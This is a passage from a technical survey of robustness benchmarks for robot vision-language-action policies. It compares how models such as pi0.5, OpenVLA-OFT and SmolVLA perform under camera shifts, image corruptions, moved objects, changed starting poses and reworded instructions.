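2. It composes the movement in that frame by blending 16 learned patterns for translation and 16 for rotation.
3. It rotates the result back into the robot's usual coordinates, $\Delta x_t = R_t\,\Delta x_t^{\text{local}}$, and the robot executes it.

Training uses ordinary demonstrations, with no labels for the local frame. Even so, one axis of the learned frame typically lay within 11 to 19° of the demonstrated direction on five kinds of movement, including turning a knob and closing a drawer. Movements are also simpler to describe in the local frame, where the actions use 1.9 independent directions by one measure, compared with 4.0 in the robot's coordinates.

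MCF-Proto scores 69.7% on the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus. Yang and colleagues compare this with OpenVLA-OFT's 59.7% from the preliminary survey; on the released variants, OpenVLA-OFT scores 56.4%. The improvement fits the coordinate explanation but is weak evidence for it, because MCF-Proto uses a different vision-language model and Yang and colleagues removed its components one at a time only on standard LIBERO. In the same comparison, MCF-Proto beats OpenVLA-OFT by 12.5 points under altered lighting, slightly more than its 10-point gain under camera changes. Lighting doesn't change the geometry, so something besides the local frame probably contributed.

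Liu, Zhai and colleagues ran a better-matched test. They started from $\pi_{0.5}$, kept the part that predicts movements in the robot's coordinates, and added parts that were each trained to predict the same movement in one camera's coordinates. In the simplest version, the added parts share the vision-language model with the original part but exchange no information with it directly. The robot executes only the original part's output, so the added parts can help only by changing what the shared model learns.

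This version raised success under camera changes from 66.2% to 73.1%. Success on standard LIBERO also rose, from 92.6% to 96.5%, so some of the gain reflects a better policy overall. The share of standard success retained under camera changes rose from 71% to 76%, a modest improvement specific to the camera. The finished system can run with or without the added parts, and it did slightly better under camera changes without them (78.4% versus 75.4%). Training in camera coordinates therefore helps even if the policy does not use them when it runs.

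Both experiments partly support the coordinate explanation. Changing how a policy represents its movements recovers some of the lost success, but correcting the image brought $\pi_{0.5}$ to 95.1% success. The starting scores differ between the studies, so the gains are not directly comparable.

### Blur, noise and hidden parts of the image

Image corruptions affect different models very differently. In LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues found that covering part of the image reduced performance the most, with retention averaging 32.7% and ranging from 22.8% to 44.2%. Unlike a moved camera, an opaque patch removes information that no policy can recover from that image alone. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeds in 62% of episodes when 10% of the image is covered and in 21.5% when 40% is covered.

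Motion blur has an average retention of 45.9%, but this average describes almost none of the models. UniVLA retains 2.3% of its clean success, while the most resistant model retains 68.6%. The success rates at each strength show three patterns:

| Policy | Mild blur (5 pixels) | Medium (9 pixels) | Strong (15 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 4.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
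| TBD-VLA | 65.5% | 66.5% | 64.5% |

Blur itself seems to have almost no effect on TBD-VLA's success rate. The rate falls about 30 points from its clean value of 95.5% at every blur strength, but it falls just as much under the faintest random noise. The drop therefore probably reflects the unexplained gap between clean and perturbed runs in this suite.

Lighting changes have little effect on $\pi_{0.5}$, whose success rate stays between 74% and 75.5% at every strength of brightness change and shadow, about the same as under the faintest noise. Camera shifts reduce it much more, to 68.5% for shifts of up to 1 cm and 5°, 46% for up to 3 cm and 10°, and 31.5% for up to 5 cm and 15°.

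These shifts are much smaller than those in LIBERO-Plus, where $\pi_{0.5}$ does better. The kind of camera movement may explain the difference in performance. The largest moves in LIBERO-Plus circle the scene or back away from it, which keeps the objects near the middle of the image. With LIBERO's 45° field of view, turning a camera sideways by 15° without moving it shifts everything by about a third of the image's width, which is a severe change for a policy that depends on where things appear in the image.

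*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) extends these tests to outdated images and to inconsistent images from different cameras. It, too, reports that policies can score well under normal conditions while making weak use of visual information.

### LIBERO-Plus scores in late 2026

Newer models still handle changes in appearance better than changes in viewpoint. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen et al., 2026) trained a version of ABot-M0 on standard LIBERO and tested it on every LIBERO-Plus variant. It solved 94.9% of the lighting variants but only 65.7% of the camera variants. ABot-M0 already receives 3D features from VGGT, so such features alone do not make a policy as tolerant of camera changes as PerAct and RVT, which act on a scene rebuilt from measured depth and known camera positions.

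Two other systems have different strengths. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) scores above 93% on lighting and background but 41.5% on camera changes. *Leap-VLA* (2026) does best on camera changes and sensor noise, and poorly on lighting and background. Its developers think this is because the policy relies on geometry and motion but has overfitted to the colours and brightness of its training images. The table gives success rates in percent for policies trained without LIBERO-Plus data.

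| Policy | Camera | Lighting | Background | Sensor noise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 | Fei and colleagues |
| PLaW-VLA | 41.5 | 93.1 | 93.6 | 55.2 | *PLaW-VLA* |
| ABot-M0 | 65.7 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | Ma and colleagues |
| MCF-Proto | 69.7 | 98.3 | 93.3 | 84.0 | Yang and colleagues |
| Leap-VLA | 77.2 | 53.5 | 55.6 | 82.6 | *Leap-VLA* |

Leap-VLA shows that camera changes are not always the harder test. Which change lowers a policy's performance most depends partly on what the policy has learned to rely on.

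MCF-Proto's 98.3% appears to be the highest published lighting score. Many current systems have little room to improve on lighting and background changes, and recent gains have come largely on other perturbations. *StellaVLA* (2026), which adds a structured demonstration of the task to the model's input, gains 23.5 points over its baseline on camera changes but little on lighting or background.

The highest score under camera changes appears to be 95.7%, which Lyu and colleagues measured for a version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues had trained on more than 20,000 perturbed demonstrations. $\pi_{0.5}$ with restored images scored 95.1% without training on moved cameras.

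## Object positions and the robot's starting pose

Moving the target object or changing the robot's starting pose makes the demonstrated arm motion miss, which moving the camera does not. The policy then has to produce a motion that may not appear in any of its demonstrations. These two changes are among those that most often bring success rates close to zero. The size of the drop also depends heavily on how researchers move the objects. On LIBERO-Object tasks, for example, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 17% of episodes in one test of moved objects and in 89.5% in another.

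### Moved objects in LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues ran three models on LIBERO-PRO. They used a separate OpenVLA network for each of the four suites, but one $\pi_0$ network and one $\pi_{0.5}$ network for all four. The model they call OpenVLA is probably the improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, because it scores 93 to 99% on the standard suites. Kim and colleagues reported 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT and 76.5% for the original model.

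The table gives the published success rates in percent. Altered objects look different but stay in their original positions. Moved objects all start in new regions, which changes both their positions and their arrangement. A new environment is another of LIBERO's five built-in environments.

| Policy | Test | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Standard | 98 | 99 | 98 | 93 |
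| OpenVLA | Altered objects | 97 | 98 | 96 | 81 |
| OpenVLA | Moved objects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenVLA | New environment | 89 | 0 | 98 | 85 |
| $\pi_0$ | Standard | 97 | 98 | 92 | 82 |
| $\pi_0$ | Altered objects | 95 | 94 | 94 | 79 |
| $\pi_0$ | Moved objects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$ | New environment | 60 | 29 | 39 | 27 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Standard | 98 | 98 | 97 | 93 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Altered objects | 97 | 98 | 97 | 92 |
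| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Moved objects | 20 | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | New environment | 46 | 73 | 46 | 46 |

Altering the objects lowers success rates very little. The one large drop, OpenVLA's 12 points on LIBERO-Long, looks like an arithmetic error, because the published average is 81% but the ten task scores behind it average 91%. No other suite average falls by more than four points. Changing the environment has much less predictable effects. For instance, OpenVLA's success rate stays at 98% on LIBERO-Goal but falls to zero on LIBERO-Object.

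When the objects are moved, OpenVLA fails in all 2,000 episodes. $\pi_0$ succeeds in ten episodes, all on two tasks from the Object suite, although its published average for that suite is zero.

$\pi_{0.5}$ does better, averaging 38% on Goal, but it succeeds in 88 to 98% of episodes on four of the ten tasks and never on the other six. It puts the bowl in the top drawer 94% of the time but never gets it onto the plate, the stove or the top of the cabinet. Across all 40 tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ scores zero on 25, more than 50% on nine, and between 2% and 20% on the remaining six. This all-or-nothing pattern suggests that the 50 episodes of a task closely resemble one another. If so, they provide little more information than one new layout would, and the 38% could change considerably with different layouts.

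### What a swap tests

*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes LIBERO-PRO's position test as a swap, where objects trade places while the instruction stays the same. A policy that repeats the demonstrated motion will reach for the wrong object and fail every time. A policy that can follow its target only a few centimetres will also fail every time. A score of zero therefore doesn't distinguish strict memorization from a real skill that works only near the training positions.

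These layouts also seem to be hard for reasons unrelated to memorization. Xu and colleagues include results for CaP-X, in which a language model writes a program that calls on learned robot skills. CaP-X is unlikely to fail by replaying a demonstration of the whole task, yet with moved objects it scores only 12% on Spatial, 22% on Object and 26% on Goal. The best version of their own method, APT, scores 62% on Spatial, 24% on Object, 10% on Goal and 12% on Long. It beats $\pi_{0.5}$ on all of these except Goal, where APT usually follows the instruction correctly but can fail to avoid obstacles. The simulator gives such an episode the same score as one in which the arm goes to the target's old position.

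### The arm's path when the target is gone

Success rates don't show what the arm does when it fails, so Zhou and colleagues also compared the paths it took. Starting from an ordinary episode, they separately moved the target, removed it, replaced it with an unrelated object, and turned the instruction into meaningless text. The arm followed nearly the same path every time.

In one of their examples, the task is to put salad dressing in a basket. When a can of alphabet soup replaces the dressing, the policy makes the usual movement and tries to pick up the soup. It also succeeds with an unfamiliar bottle of dressing in the usual place. The soup result suggests that the policy goes to that place whatever is there, so its success with the new bottle is weak evidence that it can recognize new objects. This would also explain the high scores with altered objects, since LIBERO-PRO leaves those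 objects where they were.

The moved target is the most informative of the four cases because the arm goes to the old position even though the object is still in view and the task still has a correct solution. When the target is missing, no action can succeed. Ordinary pick-up demonstrations don't teach a policy to stop and wait, so reaching for the usual place may be as sensible as any other action.

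The comparison relies on example trajectories, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how often or how closely the paths match. Replay cannot fully explain the results for $\pi_{0.5}$, because it solved more than half of the episodes after a move on each of nine tasks.

### Added objects and displaced targets in LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO-Plus's layout perturbations lower $\pi_0$'s success rate from 94.2% to 70.4%, whereas LIBERO-PRO's moved objects lower it to almost zero. The drop is smaller in LIBERO-Plus partly because its layout perturbations include added objects as well as displaced targets. Fei and colleagues found that the added objects lowered success rates only slightly for $\pi_0$ and four other models.

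The combined score does not separate variants that only add objects from variants that displace the target. For example, if half of the variants only added objects and $\pi_0$ solved 90% of those, it would have solved only about 51% of the variants with a displaced target.

Displaced targets are also easier in LIBERO-Plus than in LIBERO-PRO, because LIBERO-Plus preserves the spatial relation in the instruction, which limits how far a target can move and rules out many swaps. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models may have learned where the targets are rather than what they are. The large drops in performance support this for many positions, but the test doesn't show how a policy would perform if it had seen the same object in more places during training.

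Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LIBERO-X*, address both problems. They grade the changes in position and supply more varied training data:

- Level 1 makes small changes to object positions.
- Level 2 makes larger ones, adjusted to the space between neighbouring objects and with a safety margin.
- Level 3 changes the arrangement, for example by swapping the target with a distractor, and adds irrelevant objects.

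People used virtual reality controls to record the training set's 2,520 demonstrations, which cover 600 tasks in 100 scenes. Each scene has several tasks, so a policy cannot infer the right movement from the scene alone. Wang and colleagues still report that success falls considerably as the changes accumulate. But each level keeps the changes of the level below, so the score on level 3 doesn't isolate the effect of a swap.

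### The robot's starting pose

A policy can also fail when the objects are where they were in training but the robot starts in a different pose. The largest joint offset in Fei and colleagues' starting-pose perturbations is 0.5, or about 29° if the unit is radians. Turning only the base joint by that much would move a hand that is 60 centimetres from the base about 30 centimetres sideways.

The table compares success rates, in percent, for this family and the layout family, from the preliminary survey of ten models. OpenVLA-OFT (joint) is a version trained on all four suites together, and RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT trained further with reinforcement learning.

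| Policy | No change | Layout | Starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 31.6 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 77.1 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 72.3 | 43.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (joint) | 97.6 | 73.2 | 30.6 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 70.4 | 6.6 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.5 | 70.3 | 24.8 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 63.9 | 41.1 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 39.4 | 30.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 34.3 | 50.3 |
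| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 76.5 | 36.7 |

A new starting pose lowers the ten models' success rates by 60 points on average, twice as much as a new layout and about as much as a moved camera. $\pi_0$ falls from 94.2% to 6.6%. Even UniVLA, the most robust of the ten, has its success rate cut nearly in half. Results are similar on the released benchmark, which has 1,550 starting-pose variants, with $\pi_0$ at 6.0% and UniVLA at 46.2%.

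One likely reason is that many policies output changes in the hand's position rather than destinations. If the hand starts ten centimetres too far to the left and the policy outputs the same sequence of movements as in the demonstrations, the hand will end up ten centimetres to the left of the bowl. To correct this, the policy must detect the gap between hand and bowl and adjust for it, which it rarely had to do in training if the demonstrations all began from much the same pose. The unusual pose also produces unfamiliar joint readings and wrist camera images.

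The wrist camera helped a lot when the outside camera moved, but it is a slight disadvantage when the arm's starting pose changes. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 37.2% of episodes with it and 43.7% without it. A new starting pose changes the wrist camera's view, while the outside camera still shows the table from the usual angle. But the changed wrist view cannot be the main cause of failure, because the original OpenVLA has no wrist camera and succeeds in only 4.1% of episodes.

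Fei and colleagues attribute the losses to poor reasoning about how the arm moves. The results are equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that the policies have rarely seen images of the arm in these positions.

Xie and colleagues left the starting pose out of their tests, which is reasonable for a robot that returns to a home position before every task. But a robot may start from a different pose each time if it begins a task where the last one ended or tries again after a missed grasp.

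### A few centimetres beyond the test positions

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus show that policies fail when objects are moved, but not how much object positions already vary in the standard test. Ide and colleagues measured this for LIBERO-Object. In six of its ten tasks, the target is in the same place in all 50 initial states. In the other four, its position varies by at most 1.9 centimetres.

The task files allow more variation than this. Each defines a square five centimetres across for the target, but the stored states cover at most 39% of its width. Every test position lies within 4.8 millimetres of a starting position in the demonstrations, and within 0.7 millimetres in the six tasks where the target never moves. A gripper can usually tolerate an error of a few millimetres, so a policy that always reached for the same spot could grasp the target in most of these episodes.

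Ide and colleagues then moved only the target, leaving the rest of each stored state unchanged. For each task they tried shifts of 4, 8 and 12 centimetres in one direction, 8 centimetres in the opposite direction, and 8 centimetres sideways. This gave 50 combinations of task and shift. They ran each combination from 20 initial states, three times per state.

They counted only 27 of the 50 combinations, those on which a separate model, VLA-JEPA, had succeeded in at least 75% of its 60 episodes. The table shows how five other models did on the standard states and on these 27 combinations, all with an execution horizon of ten. SmolVLA-LP is the small model SmolVLA, trained further on LIBERO-Plus data.

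| Policy | Standard states (%) | Shifted targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 98.2 | 89.5 |
| SmolVLA-LP | 98.5 | 61.0 |
| SmolVLA | 94.3 | 36.9 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 22.1 |
| $\pi_0$ | 87.3 | 12.9 |

X-VLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ score almost the same on the standard test, but their scores differ by 67.3 points when the target moves. On one task, X-VLA goes from succeeding in every episode to failing in every episode when the target is shifted by eight centimetres. The standard test does not measure this sensitivity to position, and its score can stay high even when further fine-tuning worsens a model's performance at other positions.

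X-VLA outputs absolute hand positions, while the other four models output changes in position. Absolute outputs might make it easier for a model to learn a fixed destination, but they aren't necessary for failure, because $\pi_0$ outputs changes and does even worse.

$\pi_{0.5}$ probably scored much higher here (89.5%) than on the same suite in LIBERO-PRO (17%) because Ide and colleagues moved only one object, by at most 12 centimetres, and discarded positions that VLA-JEPA couldn't handle. In a separate test with increasing displacements, Zhou and colleagues found that $\pi_{0.5}$ still had some success at up to 0.4 units (40 centimetres if the units are metres), while OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ had none beyond 0.2. $\pi_{0.5}$ can apparently handle a target that has moved a moderate distance, but not a complete rearrangement. Run-time settings also affect the result, and at its default horizon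 of 50, $\pi_{0.5}$ scores only 40.2% on the shifted targets.

### Choosing positions with a reference model

Without the selection rule, it would be impossible to tell how much of X-VLA's loss was due to the policy itself. Moving a target can put it out of reach or against another object, and a failure in those cases isn't evidence about generalization. In three of the tasks, the sideways shift pushed the target into a neighbour, and one of the two objects slid away as the simulator settled. VLA-JEPA's successes show that a learned policy can complete most episodes with the kept shifts, using images and an instruction. Success by a scripted controller given exact object positions would be weaker evidence, because it could succeed even where the camera couldn't see the target.

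The rule doesn't guarantee that every kept episode is solvable, since a combination with a 75% success rate could include five impossible initial states out of 20. It also doesn't show that the 23 rejected combinations are impossible, since VLA-JEPA may just be bad at them. The selected positions are therefore not a fair sample of all shifts between 4 and 12 centimetres, and the scores depend on how strict the rule is. X-VLA scores 15.7% if the rule requires 50% success from the reference, and 36.1% if it requires 90%. The rule also keeps all five shifts for one task and only one for another, although each task has equal weight in the average.

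The rule may also favour models with the same strengths as VLA-JEPA. Ide and colleagues checked this by using each of the other models as the reference in turn and leaving it out of its own comparisons. Whenever at least three tasks remained, $\pi_{0.5}$ led X-VLA by 59.5 to 71.0 points. Weak references were less useful. For example, $\pi_0$ reached 50% success on only two tasks, and on those two X-VLA was slightly ahead of SmolVLA-LP, which reverses the main result.

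They also repeated VLA-JEPA's runs with new random seeds, in case some combinations had passed by luck. It passed the same 27 combinations and one more. They then tried five new shifts per task, mostly shorter ones, and VLA-JEPA passed 45 of the 50 new combinations. On these, $\pi_{0.5}$ led X-VLA by 67.6 points, almost exactly the original margin. The size of X-VLA's loss depends on the positions chosen, but its large disadvantage relative to $\pi_{0.5}$ doesn't seem to result from that choice.

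## Changes to the instruction

Rewording the instruction leaves the objects and the correct motion unchanged, so a policy should do as well as before if it either understands the new wording or ignores the instruction. When Fei and colleagues had a language model rewrite LIBERO's instructions, their ten policies lost 25.3 percentage points on average, less than under any other perturbation family except new backgrounds. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6. Testing with paraphrases alone can't determine whether a small drop like this comes from understanding the instruction or ignoring it.

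### Four controls

The mildest change is a paraphrase, though some suites reword more heavily than others. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes LIBERO-PRO's paraphrases as changes like "pick up the mug" to "grab the mug". LIBERO-Plus makes larger changes. For the task of pushing a plate to the front of the stove, one rewrite adds an irrelevant remark about turning on the burner. Another calls the plate "the flat surface used for holding food", so the policy has to identify the object from a description.

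A paraphrase must also keep the meaning of the instruction, or it describes a different task. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), one language model writes candidate paraphrases, and another, which sees only the original and the candidate, judges whether they match. A numerical measure of sentence similarity is then used to filter out candidates too far from the original.

The other controls remove or replace the instruction's meaning. The table compares two hypothetical policies, one that follows the text and one that ignores it, in a scene where the robot could do several tasks.

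| Text given to the policy | Policy that follows the text | Policy that ignores the text |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Completes the original task | Completes the original task |
| Blank | Has no way to choose a task | Completes the original task |
| Random words | Has no way to choose a task | Completes the original task |
| Instruction for a different object in the scene | Goes for the new object | Goes for the original object |

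A policy given blank or random text has no instruction to follow, so a drop in its success rate is not a fault. An unchanged success rate is more informative, because it means the policy can identify the task without the text.

### Success without a usable instruction

Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success on the LIBERO-Object suite barely changed. When they changed both the instruction and the goal to a different object in the same scene, success fell to nearly zero. In one episode the instruction named the butter, but the arm fetched the alphabet soup, which was the target in the original task.

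That episode matters because the target's new position could also explain the low score. Many policies can't reach an object away from its training position even when they identify it correctly. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) separates the two problems in LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 new tasks in LIBERO layouts. The benchmark records whether the gripper touches the named object as well as whether the task succeeds, so a policy that finds the butter and drops it gets credit for following the instruction.

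Zhou and colleagues tried meaningless instructions such as "xxx" and "fdsgfdsgsd", which likewise left the arm's path nearly unchanged. Their example also comes from a LIBERO-Object scene.

Morgan and colleagues ran all four controls in Colosseum V2 on two policies trained on the same demonstrations. ACT's success rate hardly changed under any of them. Under paraphrases, for instance, it fell by 0.28% with one arm and 0.57% with two. Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores its language input, and the small effect of random words supports this.

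The two-armed version of $\pi_{0.5}$ behaved very differently, losing 63.6% of its success under paraphrases, 72.2% with no instruction, 87.8% with another task's instruction and 91.2% with random words. The simulator kept the original goal throughout, so part of the 87.8% loss may come from episodes in which the policy correctly followed the new instruction. The loss under paraphrases is a real weakness. However, this policy succeeds in only 12.6% of episodes without perturbations. If the relative losses applied to that average, it would succeed in about 4.6% of episodes with paraphrases, 1.5% with another task's instruction and 1.1% with random words, and the last two are too close to rank.

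ACT's results also show that the images in Colosseum V2 are enough to identify the tasks ACT can do. $\pi_{0.5}$ was trained on the same scenes but still came to depend on the text. When the scene and the instruction both identify the task, the demonstrations don't determine which one a policy will use.

### Scenes that identify the task

Ide and colleagues got an apparently opposite result. They ran eight models on LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, and replaced each episode's instruction with one from a different task. Every model completed the newly instructed task in at least 75.8% of episodes, and none ever completed the original task. The table gives success rates in percent.

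| Policy | Own instruction | Another task's instruction (task it names) | Empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 81.2 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 87.4 | 86.4 | 4.8 |
| SmolVLA | 77.6 | 82.8 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA-LP | 87.2 | 86.0 | 0.0 |
| VLA-JEPA | 96.8 | 97.4 | 4.6 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 5.8 |
| EVO-1 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 3.6 |
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 98.8 | 9.2 |

The two sets of results fit together once the scenes are taken into account. A LIBERO-Object policy sees a different arrangement of groceries for each task, so it can learn which object to fetch from the arrangement alone. A LIBERO-Goal policy can't do this. Let $q_j$ be the probability that it completes task $j$ with no instruction. The starting scene is practically the same for all ten tasks, so $q_j$ doesn't depend on which task the episode is meant to test. If the policy completes at most one task per episode, its average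 score is

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} q_j \le 10\%.$$

All eight scores with an empty instruction are below this limit.

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaces every instruction in the four suites with one generic command, such as "do something", and tests a version of $\pi_0$ with an added method for handling language. This policy succeeds in 96.2% of episodes on Object, 79.0% on Spatial and 69.4% on Long, but only 5.4% on Goal.

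*LangForce* (2026) describes the cause as a "vision shortcut" and analyses it with conditional entropy, $H(\ell \mid I)$, the uncertainty about the instruction $\ell$ that remains after seeing the image $I$. If each scene has only one task, the entropy is zero, and reading the instruction can't improve the policy's predictions in training. If ten tasks are equally likely in one scene, the entropy is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits at the start of an episode, and the policy has to read the instruction to do well. *LangForce* trains a policy to rely more on the instruction. As the entropy analysis implies, this helps on Goal and makes little difference on the other three suites.

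Fei and colleagues report that a blank instruction significantly reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success only on Long, which implies that the model also coped without one on Goal. That should be impossible, because the Goal tasks share a scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. Ide and colleagues did not include OpenVLA-OFT in their control. The loss on Long is also hard to attribute to ambiguous scenes, because its ten tasks use nine different scenes. Fei and colleagues think long tasks depend more on the instruction.

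The LIBERO-Goal control is also easier than it first appears. An episode given the instruction of another task in the same scene is almost the same as a standard episode of that other task, which the policy was trained on. High scores therefore show that these models use the text to choose among ten familiar behaviours, but not that they could follow a familiar instruction in an unfamiliar scene, which Fei and colleagues tested by naming the butter in the alphabet soup scene.

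Scores on changed targets can also depend on where the software gets the instruction text. *RageVLA* (2026) cites a re-evaluation of $\pi_{0.5}$ on the LIBERO-PRO tests that change the goal. The success rate was 4% when the instructions came from the names of the task files and 26% when they came from inside the files, with the latter ranging from 10% on Object to 53% on Spatial. If a file name still describes the old task, the policy receives that task while the simulator checks the new one. The figures come from a discussion thread, and *RageVLA* could not establish which text source was used for each published score.

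### Text that LIBERO-Plus appended by mistake

LIBERO-Plus changed the instruction even in variants that tested something else, such as the camera or lighting. Its software added the perturbation's settings to the end of the task sentence, so a policy might receive the usual sentence about putting the alphabet soup in the basket followed by "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". This happened in 8,493 of the 10,030 variants (84.7%), all except the 1,537 language variants.

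Users had already reported the problem and measured how much it hurt one model's performance. Ide and colleagues then ran ten models on every variant twice, once with the released text and once with the extra text removed. Removing the extra text raised SmolVLA's success by 17.7 to 40.8 points, depending on the suite, and SmolVLA-LP's by 28.4 to 51.7 points. The other eight models' success changed by at most 8.2 points. On the language variants, whose text was the same in both runs, no model's score changed by more than one point, so random variation can't explain the large gains.

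SmolVLA-LP is the most striking case because its training included LIBERO-Plus data. On the Object variants it scored 7.3% with the released text and 59.0% without the additions. Most of the failures with the released text came from a string of numbers after the instruction, so a reader who saw only the first score would wrongly conclude that training on perturbed scenes had failed.

The correction also changes how some models rank against each other. With the released text, $\pi_0$ leads SmolVLA-LP by 36.5 points on the Object variants, but with the corrected text it trails by 12.4. Across all pairs of the ten models on the four suites, the correction reverses seven orderings, each involving a SmolVLA model. Five of these reversals remain under a stricter analysis that accounts for similarity between variants of the same task.

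The earlier findings about cameras and starting poses still hold for the other eight models, since those changes often lower scores by 40 points or more. Comparisons between perturbation families are less reliable for a model that is sensitive to extra text. The language variants had no extra text appended, so rewording an instruction could seem less harmful to SmolVLA than dimming a lamp.

### Why extra words matter

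Appended text lowered SmolVLA-LP's score even when it contained no numbers. Ide and colleagues tested the model on 100 Object variants. It scored 10.0% with the original appended settings, 62.3% with the settings removed, and 11.3% with the settings replaced by the same number of neutral English words.

They also added such words to standard LIBERO-Object, with no change to the scene. An instruction might end with "instead presumably", for example. These are the success rates in percent for four of the eight models:

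| Policy | No added words | 2 words | 8 words | 32 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA-LP | 87.4 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 69.0 | 37.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 83.2 | 82.6 | 81.0 | 66.8 |
| X-VLA | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 |

The SmolVLA models do use the instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, when the instruction was changed to name a different task, SmolVLA completed that task in 82.8% of episodes. But adding two neutral words to the end of the original instruction reduced its success from 77.6% to 16.0%. It seems to have learned ten particular sentences rather than what they mean. Poor understanding of language can therefore lead to low scores for a policy like this and high scores for one that never uses the text.

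Extra text with its own meaning can make other models fail. In LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant clause to the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.5% of its clean success. AVA-VLA kept 1.6%, while five other models kept roughly 60 to 73%, about what they keep under many mild changes in that suite. A policy that ignored its instructions could not fail this way, so the blank-instruction result on LIBERO-Object doesn't fully explain OpenVLA-OFT's behavior. The instruction's length is probably not the cause, because removing the appended settings from LIBERO-Plus changed the same model's success by at most 4.4 points. Either the content of the clause misleads the model, or the test software formats the longer instruction badly.

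Other teams have since corrected the LIBERO-Plus text in different ways. *GenPA* (2026) removes exactly the appended part and calls the original and corrected versions "Official" and "Clean". *La-JEPA* (2026) restores the training instructions, and points out that an earlier correction, made for the model Flex-$\pi$, replaced most of them with new wording. One LIBERO-Spatial instruction became "Pick the akita black bowl", which no longer identifies the target because the scene contains two identical black bowls. At least three versions of the text are in use, so LIBERO-Plus scores are hard to compare unless each paper states which version it used.

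### Paraphrases when the scene gives no clue

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests paraphrases in a setting where a policy can't work out the task from the scene. It rewords the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions, changing the words for the action, the object, or both. Seven models lost 22 to 52 points. Renaming the objects lowered performance most, even when the new names were simple synonyms. In 80 to 96% of the failures, the arm followed a path for the wrong plan, so the models usually misidentified the task rather than failing to carry it out.

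The benchmark has 4,092 paraphrases. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 870 change only the action, 259 change only the object and 2,963 change both. The overall score therefore depends mostly on the paraphrases that change both, and a model's trouble with object names is easy to miss without separate results for each type.

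The next table gives results, in percent, collected in *CoBoVLA* (2026). PRIDE is a second score from LIBERO-Para that gives more weight to success on paraphrases further from the original sentence. GSR is the method from *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding*.

| Policy | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Para | PRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | 36.1 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | 52.7 |
| VLA-Adapter with GSR | 98.0 | 70.9 | 62.0 |
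| CoBoVLA | 91.4 | 81.1 | 78.5 |

VLA-Adapter's PRIDE score is ten points below its plain success rate, so it succeeds disproportionately on the easier paraphrases. GSR raises its success rate by 24.6 points without training on any of the benchmark's paraphrases. CoBoVLA, which separates language understanding from movement control, loses the least performance, but its score comes from one attempt per paraphrase, whereas the other scores are averages over five.

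Adding eight neutral words after a LIBERO-Goal instruction leaves X-VLA's success rate at 98.2%, but paraphrasing the instruction reduces it to 62.1%. The added words leave the training sentence intact at the start of the text, where the model can still recognize it, while a paraphrase replaces it.

Robustness to wording is also largely separate from robustness to visual changes. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) measured success rates between 51.2% and 82.2% on LIBERO-Para's paraphrased instructions. The model with the highest average on LIBERO-Plus (85.3%) came fourth on LIBERO-Para, and the best model on LIBERO-Para came third on LIBERO-Plus.

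## Physical properties, control errors and changes during a task

A robot can fail even when the starting scene and the instruction look the same as in training. The object may be heavier, the motors may respond late, or the object may move after the arm starts reaching for it. In published tests, changes to mass and friction have had little measurable effect, probably in part because most policies close the gripper as far as it will go. Errors in the measured hand position, delayed commands and changes partway through an episode reduce performance much more.

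### How simulators represent physical properties

A rigid-body simulator stores a few numbers for each object and treats its shape as unchangeable. Mass determines how much force it takes to lift or accelerate the object. Damping slows a moving joint, such as a drawer slide, in proportion to its speed, and contact settings control how stiffly two touching bodies push each other apart. Size is a scaling factor on the object's shape. The friction coefficient $\mu$ limits how well surfaces resist sliding. When a gripper lifts an object of mass $m$ between two fingers that each press with force $N$, friction holds it as long as

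$$2\mu N \ge mg,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At $\mu = 0.5$, a 150-gram plate needs about 1.5 newtons from each finger.

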